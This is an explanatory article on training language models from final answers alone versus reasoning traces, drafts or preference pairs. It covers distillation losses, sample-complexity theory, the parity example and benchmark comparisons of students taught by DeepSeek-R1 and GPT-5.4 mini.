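# Training language models on final answers without the reasoning or the rejected drafts

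## What does a training example leave out when it shows only the answer?

Training on final answers means teaching a language model from finished work, such as the number at the end of a calculation, a published proof, or a program that passed its tests. The training data leaves out the reasoning, wrong turns, and discarded drafts behind that work. Developers can also include them, and a good deal of recent research compares models trained on results alone with models trained on some record of how the results were reached. Most of the text available for training is finished work, so any harm from training on it alone would be widespread.

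A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. The model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. In training, the model is run on existing text, and at each position the training program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the token that actually comes next more probable. Developers first do this on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This is called pretraining. They usually then continue on a smaller set of prompts with example responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

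*A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the loss for supervised fine-tuning, the quantity that training reduces. For one prompt $x$ and one response $y$ it is

$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ of the response, and $y_{<t}$ for the response tokens before it. Training averages this over the dataset. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.61. The sum runs over the response only, so the prompt serves as context and the model gets no score for predicting it. Also, $y_{<t}$ is always the text of the example, never what the model would have written by itself. That second point causes trouble later.

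In distillation, a student model learns from responses written by a teacher model. In self-distillation, the two are the same model. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that a student can learn from the teacher's text alone, in which case the loss above applies unchanged.

### One multiplication, five targets

Take the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" The answer is 408, and a developer could pair the prompt with any of these responses.

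| Kind of target | Text | What the student learns to predict | What it never gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 408 | The number | Every step |
| Polished solution | 17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 68 = 408. | The steps and the number | Doubts, slips, checks, other methods |
| Reasoning trace | 17 × 20 is 340. 17 × 4 is 58, so 398. Wait, 4 × 7 is 28, so 17 × 4 is 68. That makes 408. Check: 24 × 10 + 24 × 7 = 240 + 168 = 408. | Everything, including the slip, the "Wait" and the check | Separate attempts that failed |
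| Revision history | Draft 1: 17 × 20 + 4 = 344. Draft 2: 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 408. | Both drafts, or only the second | The thought that led from one draft to the other |
| Answer with a rejected sample | Preferred: 340 + 68 = 408. Rejected: 340 + 58 = 398. | Which whole response should be more probable | Where the rejected response went wrong and how to repair it |

If the tokenizer keeps 408 as a single token, the loss for the bare answer has only one term, and the student model has to produce 408 straight after the prompt, without first writing down 340 or 68. In the polished solution, those two numbers are also targets and appear before 408, so the last step is an easy addition.

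Training on the reasoning trace teaches the student what to write after a wrong 398, which the polished solution can't teach. It also teaches the student to write the wrong 58, because the loss counts every response token equally. To avoid this, a developer can leave the mistaken tokens out of the loss, so that they serve only as context, like the prompt. Developers face the same choice with the wrong first draft in a revision history.

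A rejected sample needs a different loss. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, use the standard one, direct preference optimization. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ it is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

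Here $p_0$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the model and its copy agree, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63 with $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Shen and colleagues chose. The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, so it can fall even when both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. A rejected response need not be wrong. In the data of Shen and colleagues, the preferred text is a model's real reasoning trace, and the rejected text is an imitation that another run or another model wrote for the same question and the same final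 response.

Most distillation does not train the student on comparisons between responses. According to *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026), the usual procedure is to sample several responses from the teacher and filter them, for instance by length or by whether the answer is correct. The student sees only the responses that pass, so it gets no sign that the teacher produced the others.

### The answer as a sum over rationales

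Many different chains of steps can end at 408. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, treat the rationale, the text of intermediate steps, as a variable $z$ that the data do not record. The probability of an answer is then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid z, x)$$

The probability that the solver gives the answer $y$ is the sum, over every possible rationale, of the chance that the solver follows it times the chance that it yields $y$. Phan and colleagues concentrate on the case where the rationale determines the answer. The second factor is then 1 or 0, so the sum is the combined probability of all rationales that end in $y$.

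A final answer reveals little about how it was reached. Suppose a solver is given 17 × 24. It could split 24 into 20 and 4, a sound method that gives 408. It could make a slip and get 398. Or it could round both numbers to the nearest ten, multiply 20 × 20 to get 400, and replace the last digit with the last digit of 7 × 4, which gives 408 and happens to be right.

| | Splitting | Trick | Slip | Probability of 408 |
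|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Solver B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The two solvers have the same loss on this example, 0.105, and adding more copies of it would not distinguish them. On 18 × 23, the trick gives 404 instead of 414, so solver B would fail most of the time. Answers to many different questions therefore constrain the method indirectly, but only if the bad method fails on some of the training questions.

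Training on correct answers isn't guaranteed to push a model toward sound methods. The gradient that Phan and colleagues derive raises the probability of each rationale in proportion to its share of the rationales that reached the correct answer. The trick's share is one third for solver A and eight ninths for solver B. Training on the sum therefore strengthens whichever successful method the model already favors, even if that method is a lucky trick.

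Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026), in *Position*, use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to describe the same loss of information. Unless the output fully determines the rationale, someone who has seen both the question and the output will still be uncertain about the rationale. For solver A, this uncertainty is about 0.92 bits, close to the 1 bit in a fair coin toss.

For a student trained on bare answers, the sum in the formula describes where the data came from. The student goes directly from the prompt to the answer, without writing out rationales and averaging over them, and has to match the left-hand side by whatever computation its layers can manage. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) uses separate symbols for the direct answer probability and the average over rationales because the two can differ within the same model. *Amortizing intractable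 inference in large language models* (2023) notes that a model with explicit rationales is useful when the direct route is harder to model than the individual steps, as it is in long multiplication for most people. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) turns that intuition into theorems about how many examples a learner needs.

### What a teacher's probabilities preserve

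Some information about rejected alternatives survives if the student is trained on the teacher's full probabilities and not just its chosen token. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) calls these probabilities soft targets (also known as soft labels). In the paper's example, a good classifier shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one still many times larger than it gives "carrot", and the ratio carries information about which things resemble each other. The loss at one position becomes $-\sum_a q(a)\log p_\theta(a)$, where $q(a)$ is the teacher's probability for token $a$ and $p_\theta(a)$ the student's. In ordinary fine-tuning, $q$ gives all the probability to one token. Hinton and colleagues also tested how much information the small probabilities can carry by training a small network on a large network's soft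 targets for handwritten digits, after removing every image of a 3. The small network misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and only 14 once the researchers had corrected its general bias against answering "3".

In the multiplication example, a teacher might assign a probability of 0.90 to 408 and 0.06 to 398. The student would learn that 398 is a near miss, but not why. Each probability is again a sum over rationales, so soft labels give the student more of these sums but none of the individual rationales. Singh and colleagues therefore classify training on a teacher's full output distribution, like training on its text, as distillation without rationale.

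### Whose mistakes are in the data?

The five targets differ in what they record, which is a separate matter from who wrote them. Data are on-policy when the model in training produced them in its current state and under the conditions it will face in use. Text by a person or a teacher model is off-policy. Song and Zheng point out that text by an earlier version of the model in training is off-policy too.

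The distinction matters because the loss conditions each token on the tokens before it, $y_{<t}$. Suppose a student trained on a teacher's polished solutions later writes, mistakenly, that 17 × 4 is 58. The teacher's solution doesn't show how to continue from that mistake. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes this as a limit of all fixed expert text, which gives a student no practice in recovering from its own errors. Song and Zheng connect the problem to an older result about learning by imitation: if a learner errs at a small rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's path, the total cost over $T$ steps can, in the worst case, grow in proportion to $\epsilon T^2$.

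A teacher's reasoning trace only partly helps here. It may show a recovery from one of the teacher's own mistakes, but a weaker student may make mistakes in other places. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write and the teacher supply probabilities along the student's text, including its mistakes. The teacher then has to assign probabilities after a bad start that it would not have written, and Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can mislead the student at that point.

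### Different studies, different "final answers"

Researchers use "final answer" for different things. For Hanneke and colleagues, the final output is the last symbol of a chain, in their main case a single yes or no, which is a bare answer in the terms of the table above. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, print an example in which the text under "Final Answer" includes two vectors, the condition for them to be parallel, and the steps for solving the resulting equation to get $k = -1/3$. This is a polished solution in the table's terms, and students in their answer-only condition learn from text like it. Singh and colleagues' definition is broad enough to cover anything from a class label to a full response.

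Later comparisons depend heavily on which meaning applies. If students do better on reasoning traces than on bare answers, any part of the trace could be responsible, including the plain arithmetic. If they do better on traces than on polished solutions, the cause must be something the polishing removed, since both contain the plain arithmetic. That could be doubts, checks, abandoned attempts, or simply length and detail. Training examples with traces usually contain the answer too. Zhang and colleagues join the trace and the answer into one target, so they compare an answer with the same answer preceded by a trace.

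A polished solution also narrows the range of rationales that could have led to the answer. A solver who writes 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 apparently did not use the rounding trick. This isn't certain, because people and models can find an answer by one method and then write up a different one that looks sound.

### Why finished work dominates the data

People mostly publish results. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) describe web text as the compressed outcome of a much wordier thought process, with research papers as a typical case. They note that the reasoning behind a text is usually absent from pretraining data. Phan and colleagues observe that rationales are expensive to write by hand, while collections of questions with correct answers are easier to find.

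Reasoning models write a long trace before every answer, which could supply the missing reasoning, but the companies that sell these models mostly withhold it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models, states that "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought." Users can get a summary written by a different model, but on newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 the default is an empty field. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written around GPT-5.5, also offers an optional summary in place of the raw reasoning, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summarized versions of the model's raw thoughts. These summaries omit much of the trace. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, Zhang and colleagues found that the median summary was about 592 tokens long and the median compression was about 4.2 times. They give two reasons why companies withhold traces: competitors could train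 on them, and they can expose private instructions or data.

Some models do return the full trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers models that do this and whose parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek-R1 also returns its full trace, and Zhang and colleagues used a public dataset of 114,000 examples containing its traces. They and Shen and colleagues also train models to make up a plausible trace from a question and the visible response, which works around the hidden trace but doesn't recover what the original model wrote.

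Some developers would train on answers alone even if they had the reasoning traces. Question-answer pairs are simple to collect, and leaving out the rationale keeps the student from learning a false one. Singh and colleagues point out that a written rationale may be inconsistent in style or may misdescribe how the teacher reached its output.

### Three suspected harms

The first suspected harm is that the student learns shortcuts, such as the rounding trick, that give right answers on familiar inputs without carrying out the intended procedure. Singh and colleagues expect students trained without rationales to match the teacher on typical inputs but fail on longer problems or new combinations of familiar steps. They infer this from what the output omits and report no experiment of their own on it. The concern is most serious for bare answers, which show no steps.

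The second risk is overconfidence. By the same authors' argument, a student model that copies conclusions without the checks behind them may be sure of itself where it should hesitate. Polished solutions raise the same worry, since they contain the steps but not the hesitation. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that a model expresses less doubt after learning from a version of itself that has more information, such as the solution. This doesn't settle whether its confidence matches its accuracy any worse, because a model can stop writing "wait" and still estimate its chance of being right fairly accurately.

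The third is failure to self-correct. Examples that contain no errors can't show how to correct one. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned models on 800 of their own solutions, all with correct answers and written under instructions not to express uncertainty. Accuracy fell and the models corrected themselves less often, even though the solutions included reasoning steps.

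## Why is a procedure harder to learn from answers alone?

Answers to enough different questions can show that a method is bad, as the answer to 18 × 23 does for the rounding trick. Learning theorists have worked out how many answers this can take, and how much it helps a learner to see the steps as well. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the model that most of them use.

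### One rule applied many times

In this model, a language model is a fixed rule that takes a string of tokens and returns the next token. Starting from a prompt, the rule adds $T$ tokens, one at a time. The last token is the answer, and all $T$ tokens together are the chain of thought, or chain.

The rule is the same at every step, just as a language model uses the same parameters for every token, so the learner has only one rule to find however long the chain is. In an earlier model by Malach, each step has its own rule, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $T$ even when the learner sees every step.

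The learner starts with a class of candidate rules, one of which produced the data. It trains on random prompts paired with either the last token of each chain or the whole chain. In both cases, the test scores only how well it predicts the last token for new prompts.

Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to guarantee an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. It depends on how varied the class of candidate rules is. When tokens are 0 or 1, the standard measure of variety is the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, consider rules of the form "1 if the number is above some cutoff". These rules can give the number 5 either label, but no cutoff gives 1 for the number 3 and 0 for the number 5. The same holds for any two numbers, so the VC dimension is 1.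 In ordinary learning, a class of VC dimension $d$ needs about $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples, up to a constant factor.

### How the number of examples grows with length

For a class of VC dimension $d$, Joshi and colleagues proved that a learner needs at most about $dT$ examples if it sees only answers, and about $d \log T$ if it sees chains (leaving out the factors for $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$). The bounds differ because of the number of strings the learner has to consider. If $T$ is 20, a learner with the chain only has to consider how each candidate rule behaves on the 20 strings along it. Without the chain, the hidden steps could have passed through any of about a million strings. The bound depends on the logarithm of that number, so it includes a factor of $T$ rather than $2^T$. Joshi and colleagues also built a class for which the factor of $T$ is unavoidable. Given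 fewer than $dT/2$ answers, any learner will probably be wrong at least a quarter of the time on some target rule in that class.

Hanneke and colleagues then proved that when the chain is shown, the number of examples doesn't have to grow with $T$. Their proof first splits each chain into $T$ ordinary examples, each pairing the string so far with the next token, much as the fine-tuning loss does. These examples all come from one prompt, so they don't count as $T$ independent pieces of evidence, and the proof handles this with sample compression. If a learner can rebuild its whole rule from a few of its training examples, and the rule also fits all the others, then the others work like a test set that the rule is unlikely to have fitted by luck. They build such a learner by training several rules, each on a small number of chains, and taking a majority vote on every token. The number of chains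 it has to keep depends on the class, not on $T$.

Their bound can be far from the best possible because it includes a second measure of the class that is sometimes exponentially larger than $d$. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) removed that factor. It showed that, up to constants, learning to write the whole chain takes no more examples than learning to predict one token, even under a stricter test that counts a chain as wrong if any token is wrong.

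Li's method is impractical because it builds a huge graph of possible chains for every new prompt. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reached the same rate for binary tokens with a much simpler method. They train several rules on random resamples of the data and let them vote on each token. For chains of 1,000 tokens and a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives 16 rules. Voting works because, on most prompts, most of the rules predict the right token at every step, even if different rules err at different steps. A single rule that fits all the training chains can need $\log T$ times as many examples. However, given enough extra prompts, a single rule trained on chains generated by the voting rules keeps the same guarantee as the vote.

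Hanneke and colleagues showed that almost any growth rate from constant to linear can occur when learning from answers only. Their proof uses rules that each contain a secret sequence of bits. A rule returns the next bit of its sequence if the string so far matches the start of the sequence, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the secret sequence begins 00001011 and $T$ is 4.

| Prompt | Chain | Answer |
|---|---|---|
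| 0 | 0001 | 1 |
| 00 | 0010 | 0 |
| 000 | 0101 | 1 |
| 0000 | 1011 | 1 |

This class has a VC dimension of 1 for a single step. After four steps, the answers to these four prompts are bits 5 to 8 of the sequence. Those bits can take any values, so knowing three of the answers doesn't help predict the fourth. The same holds for chains of $T$ steps, with $T$ prompts and $T$ unknown bits, so the VC dimension of the answers is $T$. In the four-step case, a learner that sees the chain for 0000 gets all four bits from one example.

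Hanneke and colleagues get slower growth by restricting where the sequence may contain a 1. If ones can appear only at positions 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, or at a shifted copy of these positions, a stretch of $T$ positions can contain at most about $\sqrt{T}$ ones. The number of answers needed then grows like $\sqrt{T}$. For 100 steps, the VC dimension is 10 rather than 100. The effect of length therefore depends on the class. Hanneke and colleagues also proved that no single dimension can both identify every class with slower-than-linear growth and bound how fast it grows.

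### Measuring the information in a chain

Two chains of equal length can differ a great deal in how useful they are. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure this by asking how easily a chain gives away a wrong rule. Let $h_\star$ be the true rule and $h$ any candidate whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. The CoT information is

$$I(\varepsilon) = \min_{h} \; -\log \Pr_x\big[h \text{ and } h_\star \text{ give the same chain and answer on } x\big]$$

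where the minimum picks out the bad candidate that is hardest to detect. For a finite class with $N$ rules, $(\log N + \log(1/\delta))/I(\varepsilon)$ chains are enough. The matching formula for answers has $\varepsilon$ in place of $I(\varepsilon)$.

Suppose the bad rule that is hardest to eliminate gives a wrong answer on 1% of prompts but a wrong chain on half of them. The chance that it matches all $m$ examples is $0.99^m$ if the learner sees only answers and $0.5^m$ if the learner sees chains. The learner needs 688 answers or 10 chains to bring that chance below one in a thousand.

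A chain that has nothing to do with the answer adds no information, and one that spells out the entire rule lets the learner finish after a single example. Altabaa and colleagues also simulated cases between these extremes. In one, the rules were small automata, machines that read a string symbol by symbol, move between a few states and then accept or reject it. The chain was the list of states visited. For strings of 10 symbols, the formula predicted that one chain would be as informative as about 600 answers, and the simulated learners needed between 100 and 1,000 times fewer examples with chains than with answers alone. Showing only the first part of the list gave most of the benefit. In the other simulation, each new bit depended on a weighted sum of the previous eight, and the predicted gain was 6-fold and the measured gain about 5-fold. These learners searched for any rule that fitted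 the data, so the simulations show how much information the chains carry, but not whether a neural network would find the rule.

### A hidden set of ten bits

Parity, or whether a sum is odd or even, illustrates that distinction clearly. Each prompt is a string of 20 random bits. Ten of the positions form a hidden set, which is the same for every prompt. The answer is 1 if the bits in those positions have an odd sum and 0 if the sum is even. There are 184,756 possible sets of ten.

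A mostly correct guess about the set matches the answers no more often than an entirely wrong one. Suppose a learner has nine positions right and one wrong. Its set includes one position it shouldn't and omits one it should include, so its answer matches the true one only when the bits at those two positions are equal, which is half the time. A set with no correct positions also matches half the time.

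Each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets, so after 20 random examples the expected number left is 0.18. A computer could find the right set by trying all 184,756, which takes almost no time. With 64 bits and a hidden set of 32, about 63 examples give the same reliability, but there are 1.8 billion billion possible sets.

Gradient training does not try out whole sets. It makes small changes that reduce the average loss, and here a small improvement in the set brings no improvement in the loss. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, explain this with an earlier theorem:

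$$\mathbb{E}_h\,\big\|\nabla L_h - \mathbb{E}_{h'}\nabla L_{h'}\big\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{F^2}{N}$$

Here $L_h$ is the average loss when $h$ is the hidden set, $F$ bounds the size of the model's own gradient, and $N$ is the number of possible sets. The left side measures how much the gradient depends on which set is hidden. The typical size of this dependence is at most $F/430$ for 20 bits. For 64 bits it is at most about $F$ divided by 1.4 billion, small enough for tiny errors in the gradient to obscure it.

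Now suppose the training examples also show whether the sum of the first two hidden bits is odd or even, then the sum of the first three, and so on up to ten. There are only 190 possible pairs for the first step. Once the learner has found the pair, there are 18 candidates for the third position, 17 for the fourth, and so on down to 11 for the tenth.

| | Answers only | Running sums shown |
|---|---|---|
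| Candidates to check | 184,756 | 190 + 18 + 17 + … + 11 = 306 |
| Examples for similar reliability | About 20 | About 11 |

The running sums cut the data needed by less than half and the search by a factor of 600. From the second step on, they also provide a useful gradient for training, because each new sum differs from the previous one by a single bit of the prompt.

The published theorems agree with this picture, with some conditions. For hidden sets that make up a fixed share of the bits, Kim and Suzuki proved that a method using only slightly inaccurate gradients of the loss on answers needs an enormous number of steps to do meaningfully better than a model that always outputs zero. Their guarantee is weaker for moderate training sets than for very large ones. When the examples also show the parities of pairs, then of pairs of pairs, and so on, a simplified one-layer transformer learns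 the task in a single gradient step. This transformer has a built-in component for combining two bits, so it only has to learn which two to combine.

Kim and Suzuki also trained such models on 100,000 strings of 64 bits with a hidden set of 32. One model wrote intermediate values but was trained to match only the final answer. Its loss never improved on that of a model that always outputs zero, even with more layers. A second model was trained to match the correct intermediate steps and also received them as context, and it solved the task. The model therefore had to learn what to write in the intermediate steps, as well as having room to write them. A third model was also trained to match the correct steps, but it built each step on its own earlier output during training. Its steps improved, but it never got the answer right, because one unsolved level makes the levels above it wrong too.

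Some algorithms can easily learn parity from answers alone. Each answer is a linear equation about the hidden set, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the set from roughly as many examples as there are bits. Kim and Suzuki note this, and also cite a proof that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model on small samples of the data, can in principle learn parity. The obstacle in their theorem applies only to learners that receive just an average over many examples.

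A learner may also need more examples because its memory is limited. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that a one-layer transformer can represent parity without intermediate steps. It also proves that learning parity from answers alone takes a number of examples exponential in the size of the hidden set if training has limited memory and makes only a few passes through the data. Such a learner can't store 20 examples and compare them, so it needs new ones. With running sums in the data, the number of examples needed grows only about as fast as the number of bits. In the paper's experiments with four-layer transformers on 30-bit strings, the number of examples needed to reach perfect accuracy rose exponentially with the size of the hidden set without the sums, but linearly when the sums were included.

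Joshi and colleagues found a gap in computation between learning from answers and learning from chains, and it doesn't depend on gradient training. Their rules compare a weighted sum of the last $d$ bits with a threshold to get the next bit. About $d^2$ answers are enough to determine a good rule, however long the chain is. But any algorithm that found the rule from answers in a reasonable time could break RSA encryption, so such an algorithm probably doesn't exist. If the learner sees the chain, every token gives a linear inequality for the weights, and standard linear programming solves these quickly. They call this gap "perhaps the biggest advantage" of training on chains.

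Parity is an extreme case because it has no useful approximation. On many real tasks, a rough method earns partial credit, and a student model trained on answers may learn that method instead of the full procedure. This concern motivates the experiments on shortcuts.

### When answers are enough

Joshi and colleagues proved that for a finite class of $N$ rules, $\frac{2}{\varepsilon}(\log N + \log(1/\delta))$ examples suffice with or without the chain, whatever its length. For example, there are only finitely many computer programs of a given length, so the number of answers needed depends on how long the program is and not on how long it runs. But finding the program is computationally infeasible in general. The guarantee is also weak for large classes, such as neural networks with a billion 16-bit parameters, for which $\log N$ is about 11 billion.

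A similar result holds in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its own attempts. Altabaa and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie that learning from outcome scores alone is not statistically harder than learning from a score for each step, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. Those factors could still be large for long tasks.

The answer can be much easier to learn than the procedure. Hanneke and colleagues constructed a class of rules with infinite VC dimension in which every rule gives the same answer whenever $T$ is even, so no examples are needed to learn it. When $T$ is odd, the answer can't be learned even from complete chains.

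### Chains without mistakes

Almost all of these theorems assume that the training chains come from the rule the learner is trying to find. The chains contain no rejected drafts and no rationales written afterwards to fit a known answer. If the rule wrote 398 and then corrected it to 408, the theory would treat 398 as one more token for the learner to reproduce. It cannot be used to test whether the learner would do better with the slip removed. Hanneke and colleagues introduce their work with the example of someone who learns mathematics from a master and sees the false starts as well as the polished proofs. Their theorems compare learning from the last token with learning from the whole chain, so they support showing the steps but do not measure the value of the false starts.

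The model is also simpler than language models in other ways. Each prompt has one correct answer, a single token long, while a theorem can have many valid proofs. The rule always produces the same chain for the same prompt, while language models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. The model doesn't represent doubt, except as words to copy.

Altabaa and colleagues examined what happens when the chains come from outside the class. If the chains are correct and come from the class, $I(\varepsilon)$ is never smaller than $\varepsilon$, so they can't hurt in terms of information. But if some candidate rule gives all the right answers and no candidate can write the chains in the data, every rule gets every chain wrong. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest wrong chains then has no basis for choosing, although it would succeed if it used only the answers. A student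 can face this problem if its teacher writes steps the student can't carry out, and researchers have looked for such cases in experiments with harmful rationales.

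## How do students trained on answers compare with students trained on reasoning?

Experiments on language models mostly agree with the theory. On problems that take several steps, students usually do better when their training text includes the reasoning. The size of the gap depends on the student, the task and the form of the answers. Part of the gap arises because training on answers alone can make a student worse.

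### A short history

In *Distilling Step-by-Step* (2023), Hsieh and colleagues trained small student models on two tasks, giving the label for a question and writing out a large teacher model's rationale for it. A comparison group learned only the labels. The students that also learned rationales reached higher accuracy with less data, even though they gave only labels when tested.

*Orca* (2023), by Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft, applied training on reasoning to general instructions. A student with 13 billion parameters was trained on GPT-4's step-by-step explanations and scored well above Vicuna, an open model of the same size trained on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. But Orca had millions of training examples and Vicuna had tens of thousands, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the explanations alone.

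In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, along with smaller Qwen and Llama models trained on 800,000 examples. Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) note in *NaturalThoughts* that DeepSeek found this distillation worked much better than reinforcement learning on the small model alone. DeepSeek's comparison did not include a student trained on R1's answers without the reasoning traces.

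### One teacher, with and without its traces

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on R1's responses to 10,000 questions from mathematics, science, programming and logic. One version of the data contained only the answers, another put a summary of the reasoning trace before each answer, and another put the full trace before it. They tested the students on MATH500 (competition mathematics), JEEBench (physics, chemistry and mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems, scored by running the code). The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

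| Training text | MATH500, Qwen | MATH500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama | LiveCodeBench, Qwen | LiveCodeBench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 | 28.9 | 13.1 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 44.0 | 21.6 | 17.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0 | 45.8 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 25.6 | 11.7 |
| Full traces and answers | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 | 33.2 | 9.8 |

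Students trained on traces scored higher than students trained on answers in every comparison, but for different reasons. On MATH500, the gap between the two Qwen students was 11.2 points. Training on answers lowered Qwen's original score by 10.2 points, while training on traces raised it by one. On JEEBench, the gap was 22.1 points, made up of a 6.7-point loss from answers and a 15.4-point gain from traces. Training on answers didn't lower Llama's score on either test, and training on traces raised its MATH500 score far more than it raised Qwen's. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had already optimized it for MATH500, in which case training on almost any new text could lower its score.

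The "answers" here are often short worked solutions, like the one for the two vectors described earlier, so the answer-only students did see steps. They didn't see the rest of the trace, and R1's traces averaged about 6,100 tokens. Students trained on traces also write at length when tested, so the comparison can't separate the effects of better training and of using more tokens to solve the problem.

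The traces hardly helped Llama with code, possibly because it ran out of tokens while still reasoning and so had no program to submit. *The Valley of Code Reasoning* (2025) reports that a Qwen 2.5 and a Llama 3.1 student both finished only about 35% of their responses after training on 10,000 code traces. After 30,000 traces, the shares rose to 58% and 71%. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 examples in total, and only some of them were about code.

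Their experiment may also understate how much traces can help with mathematics. In *NaturalThoughts*, Li and colleagues trained the same Qwen student on 10,000 randomly chosen R1 traces, and its MATH500 score rose from 69.7 to 79.0. Li and colleagues used different questions, went through the data six times instead of three, and used twice the learning rate. A survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cites two studies in which students needed several passes through the data before long traces helped.

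The survey also lists four studies in which models fine-tuned without rationales did much worse or generalized poorly. But it warns that many findings in this field are correlations. Longer rationales often come with harder problems, a different teacher or a larger token budget, and any of these could produce the improvement.

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, held most of these things fixed. They ran 1.6 million prompts through one teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, with its reasoning turned on and with it turned off. They then trained five students, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one set of responses or the other. A second large model judged whether each test answer was right, so that untidy formatting would affect the scores less.

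On mathematics and open-ended general questions, 3-billion-parameter students trained on reasoning matched or nearly matched 14-billion-parameter students trained on direct answers. Training on reasoning helped inconsistently on general multiple-choice questions, where direct answers remained competitive for students below 1.5 billion parameters and worked best for the smallest student.

With the switch off, Boizard and colleagues' teacher wrote its answers without reasoning first, whereas the answers in Zhang and colleagues' data came at the end of R1's reasoning. The direct answers could therefore be worse as answers, as well as lacking a trace. They too contain steps. For one problem about a limit, the direct response works through the algebra in 1,417 characters, and the response with reasoning has 11,225.

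### A collapse with several possible causes

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, using only its answers and OpenAI's summaries of its hidden reasoning traces as training data. Some of the results were very poor.

| Training text | MATH500, Qwen | MATH500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama | LiveCodeBench, Qwen | LiveCodeBench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
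| No fine-tuning | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 | 28.9 | 13.1 |
| Answers | 68.4 | 13.0 | 27.6 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Summaries and answers | 19.8 | 16.4 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Ten thousand examples are unlikely to have erased what Qwen knew about physics and algebra. The low scores may instead come from the format of its answers. Automatic graders often look for the result in a box or for code in a marked block, but the two GPT-5.4 mini answers that Zhang and colleagues print both end in a plain sentence. A student that answers the same way could solve a problem and still score zero. The LiveCodeBench results fit this explanation, since training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers alone lowered Qwen's score to 0.8, while training on R1's answers had left it at 25.4.

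However, format can't easily explain everything. Zhang and colleagues also trained a Qwen student on the same GPT-5.4 mini answers with long synthetic traces in front of them, and it scored 28.9 on LiveCodeBench and 76.0 on MATH500. The answers still ended the same way, but they made up a much smaller share of the training text, so they had less influence on the student's habits.

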